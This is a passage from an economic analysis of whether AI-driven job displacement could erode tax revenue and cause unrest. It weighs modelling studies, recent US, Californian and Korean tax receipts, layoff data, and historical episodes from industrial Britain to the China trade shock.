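ITIF is less worried because it calculates that the labour share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 21 percent over ten years for revenue to end the decade where it started, at about $4.7 trillion.

As a share of GDP, though, federal revenue would fall from about 17 percent to about 11 percent. ITIF assumes a 17 percent tax on labour income, which raises 9.7 percent of GDP when labour's share is 57 percent, but only 3.6 percent when its share is 21 percent. With spending at about 23 percent of GDP, roughly its current level, the deficit would double from 6 to 12 percent of GDP, and the government would borrow more than it collected.

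ITIF overstates the fall in revenue to 11 percent of GDP because it adds no tax on the profits that replace wages. Labour's share drops by 36 points, and taxing that income at 15 percent would raise 5.4 percent of GDP. This would bring revenue to a little over 16 percent of GDP, close to its starting level. But revenue recovers this much only because ITIF uses a low tax rate for labour, barely above the rate on capital. If the government had taxed the lost wages at 26 percent, the shift would cost 4 percent of GDP and revenue would end at about 13 percent. A labour share of 21 percent would therefore cost the government between 1 and 4 percent of GDP a year.

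The fall in the labour share that ITIF finds implausible would average 3.6 points a year. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share falls at about that pace, by 15 points between now and 2030. But their scenario also has 15 percent growth by then, so revenue in dollars would still rise strongly.

### Why the studies disagree

The table sets these studies beside those in which revenue falls, and beside the European study by Bastani and colleagues.

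| Study | Output | Loss of work or labour share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Suresh | Can stay flat | 10 percent of workers, or all | Federal revenue falls |
| Windfall Trust | Grows | Six sets of assumptions | Revenue flat to 15 percent lower over ten years, or up to 28 percent with support for workers |
| Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues | 0.1 or 1 percent a year extra | Up to 20 points more unemployment | Most budgets cope if growth is high |
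| Bastani and colleagues | +12 percent | Labour share falls, wages rise | EU deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of output if public services keep up |
| Dynan and colleagues | +16 to 35 percent after 30 years | Up to 6 percent of workers | Debt ratio 39 to 49 points lower |
| Yale, May 2026 | Productivity grows 2.5 percent a year | None, or a smaller labour force | Debt ratio 6 to 18 points lower in 2035 |
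| Yale, July 2026 | Grows 3.3 percent a year | Labour share falls | Revenue up to 3.3 percent higher in 2030 |
| Harris and colleagues | Once-in-a-generation boom | Up to 6 million workers | Deficit up to 5 percent of GDP lower, with more than half of that at risk |
| ITIF | Follows its past trend | Labour share falls to 21 percent | Revenue unchanged in dollars |

#### Growth

Output growth explains more of the disagreement than anything else. In Harris and colleagues' model, it affected the deficit far more than any other variable. In the rough estimate based on RAND's study, revenue fell by 3 percent when AI displaced a tenth of workers, none of them found new jobs and suppliers charged monopoly prices. About 4 percent of extra output would make up that loss if all the growth went to capital taxed at 15 percent. Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario has twice that much extra output after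 ten years.

The optimistic studies assume that someone buys the extra output. Dynan and colleagues mention the risk that rich owners would save so much of their new income that total spending fell short, but they leave it out of their estimates. RAND's study includes a fall in spending. There is also little sign so far of the growth itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that AI's effect on overall American productivity still appeared small in June 2026.

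#### Speed

In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, job losses reach 6 percent over 30 years, or about 0.2 percent of workers a year. If people work for about 40 years, about 2.5 percent retire each year, so employers could make the whole adjustment by hiring slightly fewer young people, without laying anyone off. Dynan and colleagues accept that faster change would be more disruptive.

Change could be much faster. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, nearly as large a gain as Dynan and colleagues expect after three decades. Total pay would be about the same as without AI, because it would make up 45 percent of the larger GDP instead of 60 percent of the smaller one. At the illustrative rates, revenue would be about 22 percent higher, although write-offs could delay some of it.

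#### Who owns the AI

Most studies that show an improvement are about the United States, where many of the companies that would earn the profits are based. Dynan and colleagues omit trade and international flows of money. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, the tax rate on much of the new capital income could be close to zero instead of 15 percent. This is the main reason the Windfall Trust's results for an average OECD country can be so much worse. The American studies are therefore weak evidence that Portugal's public finances would improve.

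#### Dollars, share of GDP or debt

Some of the disagreement arises only because researchers measure different things. In the harshest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, revenue rises by a quarter in dollars but falls from 20.6 to 19.1 percent of GDP, and the debt ratio is 49 points lower. A journalist could accurately report from this scenario that AI raises revenue, erodes the tax base or eases the debt problem, depending on the figure chosen.

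Over long periods, revenue as a share of GDP is more useful than revenue in dollars because it shows whether revenue is keeping up with the economy. The debt-to-GDP ratio also reflects spending, so it is closest to what lenders care about, but it depends on assumptions about future spending.

#### How well paid the displaced workers were

Bloomberg's warning is about well-paid office workers, whose job losses Dynan and colleagues do not model. They acknowledge in a footnote that when a machine replaces a worker, some income moves from wages to capital and is taxed at a different rate. They do not estimate this effect, but write that it might be small if the displaced workers were mostly low-paid, since such workers pay little income tax.

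The model by Korinek and colleagues also leaves out any wage loss from skills that are no longer useful. In their extreme scenario, pay in office jobs ends up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and pay in all other jobs 34 percent higher. A displaced office worker who finds one of those other jobs immediately earns the full wage for it. Korinek and colleagues list this as one of the model's limitations.

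In *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, from the country's Economic and Social Research Institute, middle and higher-income households lose the most on average. The tax and benefit system absorbs about half of the loss for households at the top, at the state's expense. In the same model, public finances improve if few jobs disappear and productivity rises, but come under heavy pressure if many jobs disappear.

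A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter in the harshest scenario of Dynan and colleagues. Suppose the 6 percent of workers who lose their jobs earn twice the average wage. Their earnings would then be 12 percent of all pay, or about 5 percent of GDP by the end of the period. If that income becomes profit and is taxed at 15 percent instead of the 31 percent that the product manager paid on her salary, the government loses 0.8 percent of GDP a year by then. Because the loss builds up gradually, it adds about 12 percentage points to the debt ratio over 30 years.

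Supporting the same people would cost more. Paying 10 million of them $42,400 a year would cost about 1.4 percent of GDP. That would add another 20 percentage points to the debt ratio if the number of recipients also grew gradually. The improvement would shrink from 49 points to about 17, so the debt ratio would still be lower than in CBO's projection.

The result changes if AI displaces the top tenth of earners over the 30 years, the risk that worries RAND most, and they find no other work. If they pay two-fifths of all tax on labour, as in the earlier example, and the profits that replace their pay are taxed half as much, debt rises by about 30 points. If the savings go into lower prices instead, and the government collects nothing on them, debt rises by about 60 points, which would more than cancel the improvement even before the government paid any benefits.

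## What jobs and tax receipts show so far

The US federal government collected a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, 3 percent more than the year before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). If AI were already reducing the tax that people pay on their work, the effect ought to appear early in American receipts, because many of the leading AI companies and their first customers are in the United States. The deficit grew by $217 billion despite the higher receipts because spending rose by 6 percent, and interest on the debt accounted for more than a third of the extra spending.

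### Federal taxes on pay and on profits

The quickest measure of tax on work is withholding, the income and payroll tax that employers deduct from each pay cheque and send to the government, usually within days. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* covers the first eight months of the fiscal year:

| Federal receipts, October 2025 to May 2026 | Billions of dollars | Change from a year earlier |
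|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 1,910 | +5% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,227 | +5% |
| *Part of these two that employers withheld* | *2,506* | *+4%* |
| Corporate income tax | 210 | −30% |
| Customs duties | 189 | +132% |
| Other | 119 | +5% |
| Total | 3,655 | +5% |

Withholding has grown steadily in fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* reports that it was up 4 percent after four months, and Thomson Reuters' *CBO estimates FY 2026 budget deficit hits $1.4 trillion* (2026) reports the same increase after nine months.

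Over the eight months in the table, income and payroll taxes together brought in $148 billion more than a year earlier, while corporate tax brought in $88 billion less. This is the reverse of Ramli's account, since the rise in taxes on pay more than made up for the fall in corporate tax. The Congressional Budget Office attributes that fall to the larger investment write-offs in the 2025 tax law. Data centres are a large part of that investment, so AI has probably already reduced federal revenue a little, but through purchases of chips and buildings rather than job losses.

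The government has therefore come to depend even more on households. Income and payroll taxes made up 87 percent of receipts in the first ten months of the fiscal year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026), compared with the 84 percent that RAND reported for 2024. Corporate tax made up less than 7 percent. *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context*, by the Congressional Research Service, gives 2026 estimates of 8.6 percent of GDP for individual income tax, 5.7 percent for payroll taxes and 1.2 percent for corporate tax. If income and payroll tax receipts fell by a tenth, corporate tax receipts would have to more than double to replace the money.

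Growth in total receipts can also slow for reasons unrelated to AI. Receipts were up by 5 percent after eight months but only 3 percent at the end of the year, mainly because the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs and the Treasury refunded $145 billion to importers. Without the refunds, receipts would have grown by about 6 percent.

In October 2026, however, receipts fell by $35 billion, or 9 percent, according to *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Coglianese, 2026). Most of the drop was in taxes that people pay directly rather than through withholding. These were $29 billion lower than in October 2025, when Californians affected by wildfires were paying tax bills that the government had let them postpone. Lower customs revenue also contributed, and neither cause is related to AI.

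### California's stock-market windfall

California, where many big technology companies are based, has had the opposite of Ramli's problem. Its income-tax receipts grew at double their historical rate over the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the yearly forecast by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The office credits investment gains and stock pay among people with high incomes.

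A technology company might promise an engineer stock pay of 1,000 shares a year on top of her salary. When she receives the shares, their value counts as ordinary income, and the company usually sells some of them to pay the tax. At $100 a share, she has $100,000 of extra taxable income. If enthusiasm about AI doubles the share price, she has $200,000, although her job and salary are the same. The government records the tax as withholding on pay, but the amount depends on the stock market.

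In December 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) estimated that ten large technology companies were withholding about $14 billion a year in state income tax on stock pay. That was 13 percent of all the income tax employers withheld for the state and accounted for nearly 40 percent of the growth in withholding during 2026. A year earlier, the office had estimated the total for all the state's technology companies at about $10 billion.

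This boom has not depended on job growth. In December 2025, California had fewer payroll jobs than a year before, for the first time since the pandemic, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026). Total pay in the state was growing by only about 2 percent a year, yet withholding was growing by about 8 percent, even without stock pay from the largest technology companies. The office could not fully explain the difference but suspected that it too came indirectly from the stock market.

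So a state can lose jobs and still collect much more income tax, if enough of the gains go to people in the top tax brackets. Ramli worries about this concentration of gains, but for now it is raising the government's revenue.

Tax receipts rise temporarily when AI companies go public. In November 2026, withholding was 42 percent higher than a year earlier, but $1 billion of the increase came from stock pay that became taxable when Anthropic went public, and $1.6 billion came from the timing of a holiday. Excluding both, growth was about 8 percent. In June, Stanciuc (2026) warned in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* that such windfalls might be smaller than expected. Some employees pay tax on their shares as they earn them, so little is left to tax at the listing. Others have already sold shares privately, and the richest owners can borrow against their shares instead of selling.

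#### If share prices fall

The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the boom looks like a speculative bubble. Its central forecast, which already allows for some of that risk, shows a $2 billion deficit at the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year. Yu (2026) reports in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that the gap then widens to $15 billion a year. Closing a gap that large would mean reversing essentially every expansion of state services since 2019–20 or passing a new tax bigger than the one on top earners that voters had just made permanent.

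If the market instead peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, the deficit would reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29, more than the state's reserves and borrowing could cover for long. Two days after the forecast, LAist's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026) raised the possibility that a fall in chipmaker Nvidia's shares might be the start of a crash.

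Major crashes in the past have cut California's income-tax revenue by about 30 percent for three years. The same drop today would be roughly $46 billion a year, far more than any wave of AI layoffs has caused so far. This estimate assumes that $14 billion is 13 percent of withholding, which makes total withholding about $108 billion. Withholding supplies about 70 percent of the state's income tax, so the whole tax raises roughly $154 billion.

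CalMatters (2026) describes two risks in relying on this money: AI may be overhyped, or it may take people's jobs. These risks partly offset each other. If AI disappoints, share prices fall but most office workers keep their jobs. If it replaces office workers, shares in the companies that sell it should hold up, and so should the tax on stock pay. The bad case for California is that jobs and share prices fall together, as in Citrini Research's memo.

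### Chip profits in South Korea

Countries that make AI hardware may collect their gains through corporate tax instead. South Korea is home to Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the largest makers of memory chips for AI data centres. Its finance ministry reported corporate tax receipts of 84.6 trillion won in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2024.

That is less impressive over a longer period. The same tax raised 103.6 trillion won in 2022. A slump in chip prices then pushed SK Hynix and Samsung's chip business into losses in 2023, and revenue from the tax fell to 62.5 trillion won in 2024. A government that replaced tax on salaries with tax on chip profits would have a much less steady income, even if the average were the same.

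### Jobs, layoffs and young workers

The American job market was weak in late 2026, but not in crisis. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, while hiring had stalled and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That loss is well within the survey's margin of error.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), in Fortune, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. If both figures are right, AI has so far created more construction jobs than companies say they have cut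 because of it, although many of the construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished.

The clearest evidence of a change comes from young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records for millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare jobs that AI could do much of with jobs it could not. They control for changes that affect a whole firm, so a bad year at a software company does not count as an effect of AI. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same jobs did not see a similar fall, and pay hardly changed.

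A later and more cautious study, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), uses a government survey of households and finds no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that is only just statistically significant. Both economists work at Anthropic, which sells AI systems and has an interest in the answer, though their findings fit the payroll study fairly well. Hiring can slow without unemployment rising because young people who fail to get an office job may take another job or stay in education, and so not count as unemployed.

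In the same study, workers in the most exposed jobs earn 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure. This supports the part of Ramli's argument that depends on AI affecting well-paid people. So far, though, AI has mostly affected their junior colleagues, who pay little income tax.

Labour's share of output in US private business outside farming was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Much of the decline happened in the 2000s, long before firms had any useful AI, so the record low is weak evidence about AI's effects. At the illustrative tax rates used earlier, each further percentage-point fall would cost the government about 0.11 percent of national income.

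### The tax cost of 208,000 layoffs

If all 208,000 people in Goldman's count had earned $150,000 a year, paid 30 percent of it in federal tax and never worked again, the government would lose $45,000 a year for each of them, or about $9.4 billion in total. That is 0.17 percent of its $5.40 trillion in annual revenue.

These assumptions deliberately overstate the loss. Many customer service workers earn far less than $150,000, most people who lose a job find another, and the calculation ignores tax on the money their employers saved. Even so, the estimated loss is much smaller than the $88 billion fall in corporate tax over eight months.

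The calculation also gives an idea of what it would take to cause real trouble:

| People displaced at $150,000 each | Federal tax lost a year | Share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 208,000 | $9.4 billion | 0.17% |
| 1.2 million | $54 billion | 1% |
| 6 million | $270 billion | 5% |
| 12 million | $540 billion | 10% |

Twelve million people are about 7 percent of working Americans, so here too revenue falls by a larger percentage than employment. At 5,000 layoffs a month, reaching even the second row would take 20 years. That pace is not a reliable guide to the future, because AI systems have improved greatly since most of those layoffs and firms are still learning to use them.

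### Why the layoff count could be wrong

Goldman's count depends on what companies choose to announce. A firm that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are weak, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Some companies cut staff to help pay for AI investment and call these AI layoffs too, although AI has not taken over the work. Other firms may keep quiet about replacing people with AI because they fear bad publicity. There is no particular reason to think these overcounts and undercounts cancel out. If the true number were ten times Goldman's count, the loss under the same harsh assumptions would be $94 billion a year, or 1.7 percent of revenue.

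More importantly, the count leaves out people whom firms never hired, like the young café workers in Georgieva's example. Suppose a million graduates take jobs that pay $30,000 a year less than the office jobs they would otherwise have got, and the government would have collected 30 percent of the difference. It would lose $9 billion a year, about as much as in the example with 208,000 layoffs. The loss would also grow, because people who start in worse jobs often earn less for years.

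Forecasts and tax returns can look healthy for a year after the job market weakens, because tax receipts also lag. A laid-off manager may receive several months' salary as taxable severance pay, so withholding can rise in the month she loses her job. People often don't pay tax on capital gains until the following spring.

Bookkeeping changes can affect reported income-tax receipts more than the layoffs do. The Treasury cannot tell at first how much of the withheld tax it receives from employers is income tax and how much is payroll tax, so it divides the money using estimates and corrects them later. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Treasury reclassified $34 billion of past income tax as payroll tax, more than three times the loss from all 208,000 layoffs.

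### Which numbers would move first

If Ramli were right, hiring would weaken first, because a firm can stop recruiting without the cost and bad feeling of layoffs. That has probably begun. The next sign would be the same decline among office workers in their thirties and forties, who pay much more tax. How long displaced professionals look for work and what they earn in their next job would measure that decline better than the unemployment rate.

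If AI were eliminating well-paid jobs, income-tax receipts would tend to grow more slowly than payroll-tax receipts, because losing those jobs reduces a progressive tax more. Monthly federal data can't show this reliably because the Treasury only estimates how receipts divide between the two taxes. California's data are better because the state tracks income-tax withholding every working day and its analysts estimate how much comes from stock pay. If total withholding grew by about 8 percent in 2026 and stock pay supplied 40 percent of that growth, withholding from other pay grew by roughly 5 percent.

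| Indicator | Latest reading | What would support the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed office jobs | Lower than in 2022 | The decline spreads to experienced workers |
| Pay in the next job after an office layoff | No single official series | Large and lasting cuts |
| California withholding without technology stock pay | Up by roughly 5 percent in 2026 | It falls while the economy grows |
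| Federal withholding | Up by 4 percent | It lags well behind GDP for a year, without a tax cut |
| Labour share in US private business | 53.8 percent in late 2025 | It keeps falling as productivity speeds up |
| Federal corporate tax | Down by 30 percent | It stays low after the investment boom ends |

Bond investors might react before the tax figures moved much, as they do in Citrini Research's memo. A widening gap in borrowing costs between US states that depend on income tax and those that don't would be easy to see.

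A stock-market crash could easily be mistaken for the Bloomberg scenario, because California's income-tax revenue would plunge and newspapers would blame AI. Tax on ordinary salaries would distinguish the two. After a crash, tax on stock pay and capital gains falls first, and tax on salaries follows only if the economy goes into recession. If AI is displacing well-paid workers, tax on their salaries falls while company profits, and probably share prices, hold up.

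## What history shows about lost revenue and unrest

Only earlier shocks can provide evidence on Ramli's last claim, that a long revenue shortfall leads to decades of instability, because monthly tax receipts can't test it. None of those shocks displaced well-paid office workers in many countries at once. Later budget crises and waves of job loss are more informative than the industrial revolution, which Ramli compares with AI.

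### Wages and income tax in industrial Britain

Allen (2009) estimated in *Engels' pause* that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12 percent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. He argued that the new machines raised the demand for capital, and with it the rate of profit, and that factory owners reinvested their profits until the supply of capital met that demand. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent between 1840 and 1900, which brought labour's share back to its old level.

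Nicholas Crafts, Allen's main critic, combines Allen's wage data with newer estimates of output and prices in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), and finds that labour's share of income hardly changed.

The disagreement comes from the prices used to adjust wages. Allen adjusted them for the cost of living, which is right for judging how well workers lived. To calculate labour's share, Crafts adjusted them for the prices of what the country produced, and much of that was cotton cloth that was quickly getting cheaper. Suppose a weaver's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. She is hardly better off, because she spends most of her money on food. But her employer now sells her cloth for half as much, so her pay takes up a larger share of his revenue.

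| Labour share in Britain | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Gregory Clark | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

Clark also thinks real wages rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, about as much as Allen's figure for output. Allen later used tables of income by social class and put labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. So the stagnation in living standards is disputed but plausible. Revenue from a wage tax depends on labour's share, though, and the evidence for a large fall in that share is now weak.

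Even the fall in the labour share that Allen originally estimated would not have caused a revenue crisis under a modern tax system. At the illustrative rates of 26 percent on labour and 15 percent on capital, the fall from 55.8 to 49.0 percent would have cut revenue as a share of income by 3.5 percent. Under Crafts' estimate of slower growth, output per worker rose by 26 percent over the same 40 years, so revenue per worker would still have grown by more than a fifth.

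Britain did not have a modern tax system during the pause, though. Most government revenue came from customs and excise duties. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for war with France and abolished it in 1816. Parliament brought it back in 1842, a year after the pause ended according to the press reports, and exempted incomes below £150. A handloom weaver on the 1830 wage Crafts cites, 75 old pence a week, earned about £16 a year. Most wage earners began to pay income tax only in the twentieth century, mainly during the Second World War, when the United States and Britain made employers deduct it from pay.

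According to press reports, Ramli's article says that industry drove peasants off the land, governments came to depend on taxing wages, and upheaval followed. That order does not fit Britain, where the upheavals came about a century before the state depended on taxing ordinary wages, so a collapse of income tax cannot have caused them. Allen also rejects the idea that enclosure, the fencing-off of common land, drove workers from the countryside. He notes that poor relief paid men to stay there, and that by 1801 only 36 percent of the workforce was in farming.

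#### How much of the unrest was economic

Machines clearly caused some of the unrest. Crafts accepts that the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were a response to threshing machines, which took away farm labourers' winter earnings. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, and their weekly pay fell by almost three-quarters between 1805 and 1830. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer the public's questions, links falling real wages in the late eighteenth century to violent industrial disputes. It also describes a post-war slump in the years after 1820, so machines were not the only cause.

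None of this brought down the British state. The most famous case of a budget crisis leading to revolution is France in 1789, where the king summoned a national assembly because he was running out of money. French industry had not yet mechanised much, and historians still argue about how far economic hardship explains the revolution.

The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 were poor and had no vote. Displaced lawyers and programmers would have savings, votes and some skill at lobbying, so a quick government response is more likely than it was then. AI could also spread much faster than the power loom did.

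The period after the 1970s is closer to the situation Ramli fears. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States were flat again. Yet US federal revenue has had no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades, according to Dynan and colleagues. Congress changed tax rates repeatedly over that time, and pay at the top grew quickly, which raises revenue under a progressive tax. Flat average wages are therefore not enough to cause a revenue crisis.

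### The United States after 2008 and Greece after 2009

US federal revenue fell 18 percent in two years, from $2.57 trillion in fiscal year 2007 to $2.10 trillion in 2009. That is a larger drop than the Windfall Trust's worst case over ten years, before counting support for workers. The number of US jobs fell by about 6 percent. Payroll tax receipts hardly changed, but individual income tax receipts fell by 21 percent and corporate tax receipts by 63 percent. This fits Ramli's claim that income tax revenue falls by more than employment, though much of the fall came from lost capital gains and temporary tax cuts.

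By 2013 revenue was above its 2007 level in dollars, and by 2015 it was back to its 2007 share of GDP, about 18 percent. Jobs and profits had recovered, and Congress had let temporary tax cuts expire and raised the top rate.

In the meantime the government borrowed. Federal debt more than doubled between 2007 and 2012, yet the government paid less interest in 2012 than in 2007 because interest rates had fallen so much. Frightened investors wanted US government bonds, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bought large amounts of them. Voters punished the governing party in the 2010 elections, but the political system kept functioning.

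In late 2009 a new Greek government admitted that the deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. The deficit turned out to be about 15 percent of GDP, and debt was about 127 percent. Lenders demanded interest rates that Greece could not afford, and in 2010 other euro countries and the IMF rescued it in exchange for deep spending cuts and higher taxes. The economy shrank by about a quarter and unemployment passed 27 percent.

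Greece's fiscal crisis brought down governments, but the country kept holding free elections. Prime Minister George Papandreou resigned in November 2011, and Greece had four more prime ministers by early 2015, one of them a caretaker. Papandreou's party, Pasok, fell from 44 percent of the vote in 2009 to less than 5 percent in January 2015. Greece left its last rescue programme in 2018, after about nine years of crisis and one of the deepest peacetime depressions any rich country has had.

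The main difference was the ability to borrow. The United States began with debt of about 35 percent of GDP, owed it in its own currency and had a central bank that could buy the bonds. Greece began with more than three times as much debt relative to GDP, in a currency it could not print. Greece's problem also came less from lost revenue than from years of overspending and false accounts.

Both cases apply only partly to AI. The American loss was temporary because most of the jobs came back, whereas AI might remove well-paid jobs for good. Federal debt is now about 100 percent of GDP, so the government would be in a much weaker position to respond the same way. Interest rates fell after 2008 because spending and investment collapsed, but an AI boom would probably raise them, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued at the IMF workshop. The United States would at least collect tax on the boom,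 but a country that buys its AI from abroad could face the higher interest rates without much of the extra revenue.

Euro countries are safer than Greece was in 2010 because the European Central Bank has since promised to buy the bonds of members in trouble, though on conditions that could still mean spending cuts.

### Do spending cuts cause unrest?

In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They counted the riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the New York Times. Countries had fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when government spending was rising, and about 4 when it fell by 5 percent of GDP or more.

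Hard times could cause both the cuts and the riots, so Ponticelli and Voth also allowed for growth, population, type of government and the previous year's unrest. Their model predicts the following for a shrinking economy:

| Size of the change, as a share of GDP | Incidents per 10 million people after a spending cut | After a revenue increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.38 | about 0 |
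| 10% | 0.72 | about 0 |

These figures assume that GDP falls by 2 percent that year. With a 10 percent fall, a spending cut of 1 percent of GDP would be associated with 0.27 incidents, so the model links unrest more strongly to large cuts than to deep recessions.

On average, a spending cut of 2.5 percent of GDP adds only 0.16 incidents per 10 million people, or about one in a country of 60 million. Most of the increase is in riots, demonstrations and strikes, with much less in assassinations and coups.

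To better estimate cause and effect, Ponticelli and Voth used the fact that a government is more likely to cut spending if nearby countries did so the year before, whatever the mood at home. By this method, the same cut adds 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, ten times as many as in the simpler comparison. They suggest that governments avoid cuts when people are already restless, which would hide part of the effect in the simpler comparison. But neighbours' budgets predict a country's own budget only moderately well. In its strictest version, the method scores 9.6 on the usual test of strength, just below the customary minimum of 10, and weak methods of this kind can exaggerate effects. The true effect is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

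In the Windfall Trust's worst case, even the larger estimate implies a rise in unrest well short of catastrophic. A country that collects 40 percent of GDP in tax and loses 15 percent of that revenue has a shortfall of 6 percent of GDP. If a country of 60 million people closed that gap entirely through spending cuts spread over ten years, the simple estimate implies about 2 extra incidents over the decade and the larger one about 25. At the study's average rate, such a country would have about 43 incidents in a decade anyway.

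The unrest was also short-lived. Cuts in one year had almost no connection with unrest the next year, once the model controlled for the second year's cuts. Ten extra incidents in one year led to only about one extra the year after. This is the most direct evidence against decades of instability, although a count of incidents would not capture a slow loss of trust in government.

The finding about taxes suggests that a government that has lost revenue could raise other taxes with less risk of unrest than if it cut services. But tax rises can still cause unrest. In 2018, France dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after it set off the yellow vest protests.

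#### How well the finding holds up

Ponticelli and Voth checked their result outside Europe, using automated counts of protests reported in news from around the world between 1979 and 2014. Spending cuts were again associated with more protest, and changes in revenue had no clear effect. Because they ran this check themselves, it is weaker support than a replication by other researchers would be.

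In their main data, the link appears only in full democracies. An earlier draft, *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2011), reported broadly similar responses in democracies and autocracies, so this finding seems to depend on how they analysed the data. Campante, Chor and Li (2019) give another reason to doubt that autocracies avoid such unrest. When Chinese exports slowed between 2013 and 2015, strikes increased most in the areas that lost the most trade, and local governments there spent more on public security and welfare. Lost trade, rather than budget cuts, triggered the strikes, so the study tests a related claim. It does support Ramli's point that governments have to spend more on policing just as the economy weakens.

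The 2011 draft also found that governments quickly reversed cuts that had led to unrest. If that is typical, the more likely danger is that a government can neither cut spending nor balance its budget, and keeps borrowing until lenders refuse.

We can learn little from the European data about a shock that hits well-paid workers in many countries at once. The data end in 2008, before the euro crisis, and do not distinguish rich protesters from poor ones. Cuts to public services would also hurt people who never had an office job, and those people might protest more than the displaced professionals.

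### The telephone operators

Automating a job, even a very common one, does not have to reduce employment. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next two decades mechanical switches took over more than half of the network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compared cities before and after the change.

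About 2 percent of young women with jobs had worked as operators, and that number fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job. More of them became secretaries or restaurant workers as employers found other work for them, and newspapers carried about 20 percent more advertisements for typists and waitresses after a city switched over.

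The women who already worked as operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Those who still had jobs were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, the overall employment of young women fell and did not recover.

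That exception matters for a government trying to protect its revenue, because new jobs appear more easily when people are spending. The main result is harder to apply to AI. A mechanical switch could only connect calls, so it didn't threaten typists, whereas AI might also take over the jobs that displaced workers move into. The switch was also introduced one city at a time, while an AI system can reach every office in the world on the same day. And the operators were not well paid, so the government had little income tax to lose.

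### Towns that lost work to Chinese imports

From about 2000, a surge in Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs in seven years. The national loss was modest, but some towns lost much of their industry. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses census and payroll records to follow both the towns and the workers until 2019.

By 2013, new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for the factory jobs the towns lost. But young people, women and immigrants filled most of the new jobs, and about two-thirds of the job growth was in the lowest third of the national pay range, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). Most of the original workers stayed in manufacturing with weaker pay growth, and others stopped working. The original workers also became less likely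 to move away, although economists had expected them to leave for places with more jobs.

Jobs can therefore recover without income-tax revenue recovering. Under the invented tax schedule used earlier, a town would need six new jobs paying 25,000 each to replace the income tax from one old job paying 50,000.

The lowest-paid factory workers suffered lasting job losses, but those who had been in the top third of earners had essentially caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019. That recovery is more encouraging for governments that worry about professionals. However, a skilled engineer whose factory closed could take her skills to a firm that did not compete with China, an option she would not have if AI reduced demand for those skills everywhere.

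German and Swiss losses were smaller because those countries also sold much more to China. In Japan, areas with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheaper parts. AI is likely to create a similar divide between those who sell work it can do and those who buy it.

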